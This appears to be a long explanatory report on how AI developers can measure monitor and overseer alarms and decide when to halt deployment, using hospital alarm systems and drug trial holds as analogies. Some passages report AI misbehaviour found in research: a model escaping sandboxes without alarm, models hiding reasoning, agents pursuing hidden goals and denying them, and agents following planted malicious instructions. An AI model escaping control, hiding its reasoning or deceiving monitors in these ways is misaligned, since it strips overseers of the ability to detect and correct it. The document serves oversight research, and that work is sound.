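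A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

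AISI also tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions. In the most weakly protected of its simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of rounds, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all rounds. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, but 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

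If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, companies will have to rely more on the models' actions and activations, so more of their alarms will come without explanations.

### What recent monitors achieve

Researchers usually summarise a monitor's accuracy with a number called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half:

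AUROC = P(dangerous score > safe score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Brennan and colleagues scored radiologists' half-second impressions in the same way.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. The researchers trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts. Most were existing conversations to which they had added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

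They then tested the probes on agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Some agents had a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything like this, and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". In two sets of tests, the best probes had AUROCs of 98.7 and 98.0 per cent. The best text monitors, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, scored 97.7 and 97.6 per cent and cost far more to run.

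The difference looks larger at a fixed false-alarm rate. With both monitors set to flag 1 per cent of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught more of the steps taken after the side task began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. The gap was 25 to 28 percentage points. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure detection, so the 1 per cent rate was guaranteed on those steps but might not hold on new data. They also tried monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the providers blocked many requests, so the comparison with the strongest text monitors is incomplete.

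Probes have a clearer advantage when the text doesn't show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Nobody could identify the lies by reading them, because the same denial would be true if it came from a different model. The probes' AUROC was between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent for five of the eight models, but only 63 per cent for the worst. A simpler method, which measured the model's own tendency to admit the lie, did about as well on the typical model.

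One of these models had a hidden goal only when its instructions described the user as a business customer. In that setting, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. For users on the free tier, it flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when dealing with free-tier users. If so, the absence of an alarm during testing is weak evidence of how a model will behave in conditions the testers did not create.

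Anomaly detectors have a less consistent record. Johnston and colleagues tested many designs on two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and none worked across all models and tasks. Detectors generally did well on arithmetic, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 for subtraction on both models. On questions about city populations, the average was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, although both had learned to use the faulty rule. On judging a text's sentiment, the average was close to 0.5 for both.

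In Johnston and colleagues' comparison, most of the activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between designs. Alarms from three such detectors may therefore be little more informative than an alarm from one, just as two testers' alarms add little to each other when both testers reacted to the same odd phrase.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect user requests for help with cyberattacks, rather than dangerous conduct by the model itself. The probes show how much error rates can change with the type of input. All but one of the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts.

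| Probe design | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
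| Highest single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

The five designs perform similarly on short prompts. On long prompts, averaging scores over all the tokens dilutes the signal, while relying on the highest-scoring single tokens triggers alarms on most harmless prompts. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the design that averages scores over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. Their findings informed the probes now used on Gemini.

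The likelihood ratio of the chosen probe depends on which safe cases it is tested on. On short prompts, it caught 91.4 per cent of attacks and flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary traffic, a ratio of about 130. But it flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, which lowers the ratio to about 14 for those questions. A company that used the first ratio for a product used mainly by security professionals would greatly overestimate how strongly an alarm indicates an attack.

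Kramár and colleagues also passed uncertain cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their system treats a prompt as safe if the first monitor's score is below one threshold, as an attack if it is above a higher one, and as uncertain in between. Using the language model for about 8 per cent of prompts gave fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### Why a good ranking can still make a poor alarm

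A company acts on alarms, which require a threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how far a monitor's AUROC can diverge from the performance of its alarms. In one of the paper's four tests, an agent built on a small language model read material containing a planted malicious instruction. The monitor then used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times.

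One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 across the individual attempts. But when Gao set its threshold to limit false alarms to 5 per cent of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every dangerous case. Suppose there are 100 safe cases, and every dangerous case scores higher than 92 of them but lower than the other 8. The AUROC is 0.92. A threshold that allows five false alarms has to sit among the eight highest safe scores, above every dangerous case, so the monitor catches nothing. The AUROC is high because dangerous cases score higher than most safe ones, but the alarm threshold depends only on the few safe cases with the highest scores.

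A second cause of Gao's result is that the AUROC counted single attempts, while the alarm rates counted cases of up to ten attempts. The test was also small, with 38 dangerous cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 and classed this as too few. But if the monitor could catch 8 per cent of such cases, and the cases were independent, it would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of missing all 38.

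AUROC can also hide improvements. Gao also tested how well monitors recognise high-stakes requests. Adding activations to a text-based monitor raised its AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but at the 5 per cent threshold it raised the share of these requests caught from 38 to 64 per cent. Hollinsworth and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared probes with text monitors. A decision-maker should therefore ask for the sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the threshold the company will use, and treat AUROC as a way to compare designs during development.

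### Certifying a false-alarm limit

Engineers set a threshold by running the monitor on safe cases not used in its training. Suppose they use m such cases and set the threshold at the highest score among them, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. They want to be 95 per cent confident that the monitor will flag no more than 5 per cent of new safe cases.

The threshold will be too low only if none of the m cases came from the top 5 per cent of safe scores. Each case has a 95 per cent chance of falling outside that top group. If the cases are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times, and this must be no more than 5 per cent:

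0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59 safe cases. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10 per cent limit and 299 for a 1 per cent limit. If the engineers want a threshold low enough that one test case exceeds it, they need 93 safe cases for a 5 per cent limit.

This also shows how little a company can establish from a human overseer's record. The overseer in the earlier example reviewed 40 clean releases. Even if none had prompted a false alarm, the company could be 95 per cent confident only that the overseer's true false-alarm rate was below about 7 per cent.

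The 59 cases must be independent, so many readings from one task don't count as separate cases. In Gao's test of an agent using business software, the final test data contained 2,237 readings of the agent's activations, but the data for setting the threshold came from only 23 independent kinds of safe task. That was too few for even a 10 per cent limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

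This kind of certificate covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm would pass, so engineers also need dangerous cases to measure sensitivity. They can create these by planting faults, as in tests of human overseers, but in both cases the planted faults may not resemble real ones.

The calculation also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the test cases. In the test with planted instructions, Gao had 100 safe cases, enough to certify with 95 per cent confidence that the main activation monitor's false-alarm rate was below 8.9 per cent. On the final test data, this monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7 per cent). Two others, also set for a 10 per cent limit, raised them in 15 of 75 (20 per cent). Gao calculates that if both sets of cases had the same source, 14 or more false alarms would occur by chance only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so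 the sources almost certainly differed.

An error of this size matters to whoever receives the alarm. If 10 per cent of cases are dangerous, and a monitor catches half of those with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, its likelihood ratio is 5 and the probability of danger after an alarm is about 36 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the probability to about 22 per cent.

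The false-alarm rate can also be acceptable on average but high for one group of users. At the 5 per cent threshold, Gao's text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7 per cent of all cases but in 14.3 per cent of those involving the messaging service Slack. The Slack figure is unreliable because it represents only 2 cases out of 14, but a company with enough data should check its main products separately.

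### How false alarms add up over a task

A monitor that checks an agent repeatedly during one task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, a monitor that makes ten checks per task will raise at least one false alarm on about 40 per cent of safe tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

| Independent checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
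| Safe tasks with at least one alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Checks of the same task usually share some errors. If a monitor raises false alarms on 5 per cent of safe tasks at each check, the rate over ten checks can range from 5 per cent, if it makes exactly the same errors every time, to 50 per cent, if its errors never coincide. A company therefore can't work out from the rate per check alone how many tasks its staff will have to investigate. Even the 1 per cent rate per step that Hollinsworth and colleagues used would produce false alarms on about 39 per cent of safe tasks if each task had 50 steps and the errors were independent.

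Engineers can avoid this problem by certifying whole tasks, counting the monitor's highest score in each safe task as a single case. Then 59 independent safe tasks are enough for a 5 per cent limit per task, however many checks each task contains and however closely their errors are linked. But the threshold will be higher than one set on single checks, so the monitor may miss more real danger.

A company can also accept frequent alarms at the first stage if they are easy to check. OpenAI's token-by-token classifiers would produce many alarms even at a tiny error rate, but those alarms lead only to further automated review. The company then needs to certify how often the whole system alerts a person or triggers a halt.

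### Retesting after an update

A certificate applies to one fixed monitor and one source of safe cases. When a company updates the monitored model, its activations change, and the probe's weights may no longer match them. A monitor that reads text is less directly affected, but the updated model may write or act differently. Johnston and colleagues' results for Mistral and Llama show that a method that works on one model can fail on another, though two versions of the same model would usually differ less than those two do.

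After updating a model, engineers should test the monitor on the new version with at least 59 safe tasks and a fresh set of dangerous ones. They can reuse old prompts if nobody has since adjusted the monitor to suit them, but they can't reuse the old scores. They should also retest when customers begin using the model for a new kind of work.

Gao points out that a single certificate gives no joint guarantee over a series of redeployments. Each certificate has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so over ten updates the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 40 per cent if the errors are independent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the company could require 99.5 per cent confidence each time, which raises the minimum number of safe cases from 59 to 104.

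Dangerous examples are harder to replace because an updated model may have misbehaved only a few times. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 examples of the target behaviour. For the best probes, adding hundreds or thousands of normal examples raised the average AUROC by about 0.05, compared with using equal numbers of both kinds. Adding one example written by a language model for each real example of the behaviour helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding 10 or 20 for each real example made the probes worse.

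These probes detected spam and dishonest answers under pressure, but Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that this doesn't guarantee they will detect new and complex kinds of misbehaviour. A few examples may be enough to rebuild a probe but too few to measure its sensitivity. If a probe catches all of five new examples, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 55 per cent.

### Sorting alarms for human review

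Even a well-tested monitor may raise more alarms than people can investigate. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined four combinations of safety monitors and test sets and found that 39.4 to 57.9 per cent of the alarms were false. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary use, where dangerous cases are far rarer than in most test sets.

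Checking the alarms with the lowest danger scores first was no better than picking at random for finding false alarms. Of 510 alarms, 239 were false, so a random selection of 27 would contain about 13 false ones. The 27 alarms with the lowest scores contained 12.

Yan and colleagues instead trained a separate model to rank the alarms. For each combination, they gave it 40 cases that had raised no alarm and that people had verified as safe, along with a set of unchecked alarms. False alarms are safe cases that the monitor misclassified, whereas it classified the verified cases correctly, so the method adjusts the verified cases to look more like alarms. It also avoids treating every unchecked alarm as a real danger. The results below are averages over three runs.

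| Alarms reviewed | False alarms found, lowest danger score first | False alarms found, new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (5%) | 12 | 22.7 |
| 52 (10%) | 24 | 37 |
| 104 (20%) | 50 | 65 |

In a larger test of 4,054 alarms, the top 5 per cent of the new ranking contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for the best single competing method.

Yan and colleagues use the ranking only to decide which alarms people review first, and every alarm stays in force until someone has checked it. Of the 104 alarms that the method ranked as most likely to be false, about 39 were genuine, so a company that automatically dismissed all 104 would have missed those genuine alarms. Starting with the likely false alarms frees harmless tasks sooner but leaves the real dangers until later, so reviewers who are mainly worried about a serious incident should start with the alarms most likely to be genuine.

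## Setting the rule for when an alarm halts deployment, and for how long

Once a company has estimated how likely an alarm is to be right, it must decide whether that probability justifies a halt. A 5 per cent chance of danger may justify waiting three days but not three months.

### The halt threshold

The decision depends on four quantities. The first is p, the probability, given the alarm, that the system has a dangerous fault. The second is L, the loss if the company releases a faulty system, including harm to users and the public as well as to the company. The third is C, the cost of the halt, which the company incurs whether or not the system is faulty. The fourth is e, the chance that the halt averts the loss if the system is faulty.

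If the company goes ahead, its expected loss is pL. If it halts, it pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L, because the halt may fail. Halting is cheaper on average when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL, or p > C / (e × L)

The right-hand side is the halt threshold.

Engineers can use a halt to fix a fault that the overseer has named, but after an unexplained alarm they must first find the fault, so e is mostly the chance that an investigation finds it. If nobody investigates, e is close to zero and the threshold rises above 100 per cent, so the halt wastes money however good the overseer is.

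This example uses the overseer from the planted-fault test, whose alarms had a likelihood ratio of 6, and assumes that 1 per cent of releases have a severe fault. An alarm then raises the odds of a severe fault from 1:99 to 6:99, a probability of 5.7 per cent. The example also assumes that each day of delay costs $2 million, a faulty release would cause a loss of $300 million, and an investigation has a 60 per cent chance of finding the fault. The table also shows a weaker overseer with a ratio of 2.8, the figure for Spanish GPs' sense of alarm.

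| Halt | Cost | Threshold | Ratio of 6 (5.7% chance of danger) | Ratio of 2.8 (2.75% chance of danger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | $6 million | 3.3% | Halt | Release |
| Two weeks | $28 million | 15.6% | Release | Release |

A two-week investigation might find more than a three-day one, but the answer would be the same even if it were certain to find the fault, because the threshold would be 9.3 per cent, still above 5.7 per cent.

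The same calculation determines whether to extend a halt. If three days of searching find nothing, the odds of danger fall from 6:99 to 2.4:99, because the search would have missed 40 per cent of real faults. The probability of danger is then about 2.4 per cent, which is below the threshold for halting another three days, so the halt should lapse. A second search would probably also catch a smaller share of faults than the first, since a fault that escapes one search is likely to be hard to find.

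The ratio of 6 is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.3 to 15.7, and the three-day halt breaks even at a ratio of about 3.4. The evidence still favours the halt, because releasing by mistake could lose the company far more than halting by mistake. If the true ratio is 2.3, the halt costs on average $1.9 million more than it saves. If it is 15.7, a company that releases anyway gives up an average saving of $18.6 million.

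### Catastrophic losses and unknown base rates

With the other figures unchanged, an alarm should affect the decision to halt for three days only if the loss would be between about $175 million and $2.2 billion. Below that range, the company should release even after an alarm. Above it, the company should halt even without an alarm, because the chance of danger is still 0.45 per cent.

The threshold for halting approaches zero as L grows, so a critic could object that anyone who wants a halt only has to describe a bad enough disaster. The arithmetic does have this consequence, but it applies equally to releases that worry nobody. If a faulty release could cause a $30 billion loss and 1 per cent of releases were that dangerous, the company should routinely search every release for three days, even without an alarm.

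The critic's disaster also needs its own base rate and likelihood ratio, because a larger possible loss does not make the overseer better at detecting the fault that would cause it. Suppose that 1 release in 10,000 could cause the $30 billion loss. A three-day halt is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above about 0.03 per cent. If the overseer's ratio of 6 applies to this kind of fault, an alarm raises the probability to 0.06 per cent, which justifies the halt. If the ratio comes from tests on flattery and the overseer cannot recognise catastrophic faults, the probability stays at 0.01 per cent, which is below the threshold.

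The objection still has some force when nobody can estimate these figures, because multiplying a guess by an enormous loss produces a number that mostly reflects the guess. A company can reduce this problem by deciding in advance how long it will halt on an unexplained alarm about irreversible harm, so that staff don't have to argue about L each time. Anyone who thinks the possible loss has no limit will find that period too short, and the formula cannot settle the disagreement.

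An unknown base rate is often less of a problem, because the company can calculate how high the rate must be to justify a halt. In the $300 million example, an alarm with a ratio of 6 justifies a three-day halt if more than about 0.6 per cent of releases are dangerous, and a two-week halt if more than about 3 per cent are. Managers who disagree about whether the base rate is 1 or 2 per cent therefore still agree on a three-day halt. They need to settle the question only if some of them think the rate is below about 0.6 per cent or above about 3 per cent.

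### When to multiply alarms together

Two alarms can justify a halt that neither would justify alone. If the base rate of danger is 1 per cent and two independent overseers each raise an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 6, the ratios multiply to 36. The probability of danger is then about 27 per cent, which is enough for the two-week halt.

Two overseers are independent here if a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely among safe releases, and the same holds for correct alarms among dangerous releases. Two good overseers can be independent and still often agree about dangerous releases. False alarms about the same safe releases suggest that they aren't independent.

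The company can measure the ratio for the pair instead of assuming independence. Suppose both overseers reviewed the same 40 faulty and 40 clean releases, and each raised 24 correct alarms and 4 false ones. If their errors were independent, they would both raise an alarm on about 14 of the faulty releases and fewer than one of the clean ones. Suppose they instead both raised alarms on 18 faulty releases and 2 clean ones. The ratio for a joint alarm is then (18/40) / (2/40), or 9. This gives a probability of 8.3 per cent, which supports the three-day halt but not the two-week one. Two shared false alarms are too few to give a precise ratio, but they are enough reason not to use 36, the ratio that assumes independence.

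Two testers with similar training, or two monitors of similar design, are likely to make the same errors. A human tester and an activation probe may be more independent, unless engineers trained the probe on examples the tester had labelled.

An overseer's silence is also evidence. If one overseer raises an alarm and an equally good, independent one stays silent, the combined likelihood ratio is about 2.7. The chance of danger here is then 2.6 per cent, which is too low to justify even a three-day halt.

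### What frequent false alarms cost

At a 5.7 per cent chance of danger, about 94 of every 100 alarms are false, but the halts can still be worthwhile. In the example, 100 three-day halts would cost $600 million and prevent an average loss of about $1,030 million. This assumes investigators continue to find 60 per cent of the real faults. If they found fewer than 35 per cent, the halts would cost more than they saved.

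Investigators may well become less thorough. People who deal with many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. They can also lose trust in the alarm, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. Either would lower e and so reduce the value of halting for the next alarm, even if that alarm is correct.

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, recorded how clinicians at one American hospital responded when nurses became more worried about a patient. Nurses rated their worry from 0 to 4. When the score rose to 3, they contacted a physician or other responsible clinician in 97 per cent of cases, but the clinician came to the bedside in only 38 per cent. When it rose to 4, the clinician came in 43 per cent. Reviewers later judged that 77 per cent of the potential deteriorations nurses had identified were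 real and deserved a bedside assessment, so clinicians probably stayed away from some patients they should have seen. The data don't show whether earlier false alarms had made the clinicians reluctant to come.

An alarm can also reach the right people and still achieve little. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, an algorithm's warnings about 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital either went straight to an emergency team or were withheld. Almost the same share of patients moved to intensive care with the alerts (17.8 per cent) as without them (18.2 per cent).

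A company does better to accept weak alarms and respond to them with minor measures, keeping disruptive halts for strong ones. If it asked overseers to speak up only when they felt strongly, it would miss more real faults. Several institutions outside AI already have rules that match the response to the strength of the alarm.

### Hospital teams that nurses can call on worry alone

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, which goes to patients on ordinary wards who may be deteriorating. Staff can usually call the team when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a set limit, and many hospitals also let nurses call it because of worry alone. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues explain in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015) that nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition, without relying on routine vital signs, and that the worry criterion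 lets them act on that intuition.

Nurses' worry is a strong signal that a patient may need intensive care. Romero-Brufau and colleagues collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts in units with about 100 beds. On a typical day, a patient had a 0.15 per cent chance of needing a transfer to intensive care. After a worry score of 3 or 4, the chance of a transfer in the next 24 hours was 2.6 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 17.8. After a score of 4, the highest level, it was 5.8 per cent, a ratio of 40.4, so about 94 per cent of these patients were not transferred in that time.

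These ratios probably overstate how much the nurses could foresee. Worried nurses nearly always contacted a clinician, who could then arrange the transfer, so the worry may have caused some of the transfers that appeared to confirm it. Romero-Brufau and colleagues also could not separate worry based on intuition from worry based on conscious analysis. A nurse who had seen a patient's blood pressure collapse would report high worry and could explain why.

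An accurate alarm does not guarantee that the response helps. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team or continue as usual. Staff could call the team for abnormal vital signs or if they were seriously worried about a patient. Emergency calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the teams, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.31 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.86 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

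MERIT tested the whole system rather than worry alone, and staff often did not use it. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30 per cent. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, which found lower long-term mortality at a single hospital, points out that MERIT had too few hospitals to detect a moderate benefit. The single hospital had spent 12 months preparing staff, compared with four months in MERIT, and its staff made 5.6 times as many calls per patient. But a before-and-after comparison at one hospital is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and surgical patients may differ from other patients.

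Later evidence is more encouraging but not conclusive. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* reports that the nationwide introduction of rapid response systems in the Netherlands coincided with a fall in a combined measure of serious events, including cardiac arrests. ILCOR, an international body that reviews evidence on resuscitation, still describes the effect on survival and cardiac arrests as uncertain (*Medical emergency systems rapid response teams for adult in hospital patients*).

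CONCERN, a machine-learning model, uses patterns in nurses' records to detect their concern about a patient without asking them. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, these patterns include how often and when nurses assess a patient, since nurses check more often on patients who worry them. The model displays a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name and does not interrupt anyone's work.

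Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show the icon or not. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower in units that showed the icon. NEJM Journal Watch gives the absolute rates as 0.55 per cent with the icon and 0.95 per cent without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9 per cent, perhaps because staff recognised danger sooner.

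The trial may have exaggerated the benefit because it counted a death only if it was the patient's first adverse event. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and then died may therefore be missing from the total. Such transfers were more common with the icon, so some deaths in that group may not have been counted. Even so, the trial is the best evidence so far that acting on nurses' worry can save lives. Staff could respond with very little effort by looking at the patient again.

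### Martha's Rule

England's National Health Service has extended the right to raise an alarm to patients and their families. Under Martha's Rule, introduced after the death of Martha Mills, patients, relatives and staff can request a rapid review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. When staff make the request, a different team carries out the review. People requesting a review do not have to name a diagnosis.

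NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) records 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026.

| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 13 per cent led to a transfer or specialist referral and 45 per cent to another change in treatment. In the other 42 per cent, the reviewers gave advice but changed nothing. Many of the calls that were not about acute deterioration were still useful, since 37 per cent of them raised another clinical concern, such as a delayed medicine.

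Martha's Rule led to only 1,180 calls in March 2026, while English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the scheme will reach every accident and emergency department by March 2028.

Hospitals also compared the calls with early warning scores, which combine vital signs into a single number. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration, and in 81 per cent of these cases it was too low to trigger a review. NHS England infers that the scheme finds patients whom the scores miss. It probably does find some, but people use Martha's Rule when nobody is responding to them. Patients with high scores would often have had a review already, so fewer of them would call. The 81 per cent figure therefore does not show that worry is more sensitive than the scores, and nobody can say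 how many lives the calls have saved without a comparison group.

### Cancer referrals on a doctor's suspicion

Rules for cancer referral come closer to a numerical threshold. UK urgent referral pathways for specific cancers use a risk threshold of 3 per cent, according to *Risk of cancer and serious disease in Danish patients with urgent referral* (Grønnemose, Hansen and colleagues, 2024). At that level, the health service investigates about 32 patients without cancer for each one who has it. The threshold is low because a late diagnosis is far worse than an investigation that finds no cancer.

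These pathways work poorly for patients whose symptoms do not point to a particular organ, so Denmark introduced another pathway in 2011. Its listed signs include weight loss, fatigue, abnormal blood tests and the GP's gut feeling that the patient has cancer. The GP must first examine the patient fully and order a set panel of blood tests. The patient then goes to a diagnostic centre, usually for a scan. At the centre that Grønnemose and colleagues studied, the median investigation took 7 days, and 91 per cent finished within the recommended 22.

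Between 2014 and 2021, 20.2 per cent of the centre's 6,698 referrals led to a cancer diagnosis. This figure doesn't measure the predictive value of gut feeling alone, because most patients had other signs too. But the yearly figures show that a smaller share of referrals led to a diagnosis when doctors used the pathway more freely. The centre received 299 referrals in 2014 and 688 in 2016, from a population of almost the same size, and the number of cancers diagnosed rose from 118 to 157. The 389 extra referrals led to 39 extra diagnoses, or about 10 per cent, although the average for 2016 was still 23 per cent. Other things may also have changed in those two years, since the centre had opened only in 2013. A company reviewing its halt rule should likewise look at the alarms that a looser rule would add, because the average across all alarms can still be good when many of the added halts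 are worthless.

A similar pathway in Oxfordshire, England, accepts a GP's gut feeling as a reason for cancer referral. In *Building the case for the use of gut feelings in cancer referrals* (2021), Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues interviewed 21 patients referred through it. All of them had also met at least one other criterion, so even here doctors rarely relied on the feeling alone. Patients accepted gut feeling as a reason to order tests, but some objected to using it to delay or refuse them.

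A GP whose gut feelings were right one time in ten would be doing well by the standard of a 3 per cent threshold, but one patient said that such a GP would have a problem. People naturally judge an alarm by how often it is wrong and forget to compare the burden of checking with the harm of missing a real case. Overseers of AI systems would face the same complaint, since fewer than 6 in 100 alarms in the worked example are right.

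### Clinical holds on drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial before fully explaining why. It does this with a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one in progress. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the agency can impose a hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to send a written explanation. FDA's *IND application procedures clinical hold* adds that the agency first tries to resolve the problem with the company running the trial, unless patients face immediate and serious risk.

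A clinical hold must be justified, however. The order must identify the trials it covers and briefly explain its basis, and the regulation lists the permitted grounds, so an official could not issue one on a bad feeling alone. But one of the grounds is that the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. The FDA does not then have to show that the drug is dangerous, so this ground is useful to an official whose unease leads them to notice a gap in the evidence.

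When a hold begins during a trial, the company may not enrol new patients, and existing patients should stop taking the drug unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. The FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* notes that a hold may also be partial. Once the company has sent a complete response to the problems in the order, the agency has 30 days to reply. Even if it misses that deadline, the trial stays suspended until the FDA lifts the hold.

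AI companies could usefully copy drug holds by ordering a halt quickly, defining its scope and setting a deadline for a written account. For an unexplained alarm, that account could describe what the overseer saw and how the investigation went, without inventing a reason for the unease. The open-ended duration of drug holds would work badly for AI companies. A drug company can end a hold by correcting the stated deficiency, but a developer facing an unexplained alarm has no stated deficiency to correct. The halt therefore needs an expiry date, with an extension only if the investigation finds something or its remaining work justifies a longer halt.

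### A graded scheme

Most of these institutions respond to a weak alarm with a milder measure than a full stop. An AI company can do the same by adding responses milder and stronger than the three-day halt. In this table, the figures for the three-day halt come from the earlier example, and the others are invented. The loss is again $300 million.

| Response | Cost | Share of expected loss averted | Use when the chance of danger exceeds |
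|---|---|---|---|
| Release, with closer watching | $0.3 million | 15% | 0.7% |
| Release to a small group for three days | $1.5 million | 30% | 2.7% |
| Three-day halt with an investigation | $6 million | 60% | 5.0% |
| Full withdrawal and retraining | $60 million | 95% | 51% |

Each threshold compares a response with the one above it in the table. A three-day halt costs $4.5 million more than a limited release and averts another 30 per cent of the expected loss, so its threshold is 4.5 / (0.3 × 300), or 5.0 per cent. This is higher than the 3.3 per cent calculated earlier because the halt is now compared with a limited release, which already prevents some of the harm for less money, instead of with doing nothing.

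An alarm from the overseer with a ratio of 6 still triggers the three-day halt, because it puts the chance of danger at 5.7 per cent. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.4 per cent, and the company releases the system and monitors it more closely. An alarm from the weaker overseer puts the chance at 2.75 per cent, which narrowly justifies a limited release. The company would have ignored that alarm under a rule that allowed only a halt or a full release.

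Almost no unexplained alarm is strong enough evidence to justify full withdrawal. At a 1 per cent base rate, withdrawal would require a combined likelihood ratio of about 105, but two independent overseers with ratios of 6 each provide only 36. The company should normally withdraw and retrain a system only after investigators have found a fault.

The steps depend on the kind of release. A developer cannot recall open weights, so the first two responses prevent almost nothing. That leaves only halting or releasing, and the threshold returns to 3.3 per cent, or lower if the loss would be greater. For a system already in service, withdrawal may be much less disruptive than the table shows. If the company has kept an earlier version that it trusts more, it can switch users back while it investigates, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within about a day. Keeping such a version ready makes a halt less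 disruptive, so the company can act on weaker alarms.

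## Investigating an alarm and recording it in the safety case

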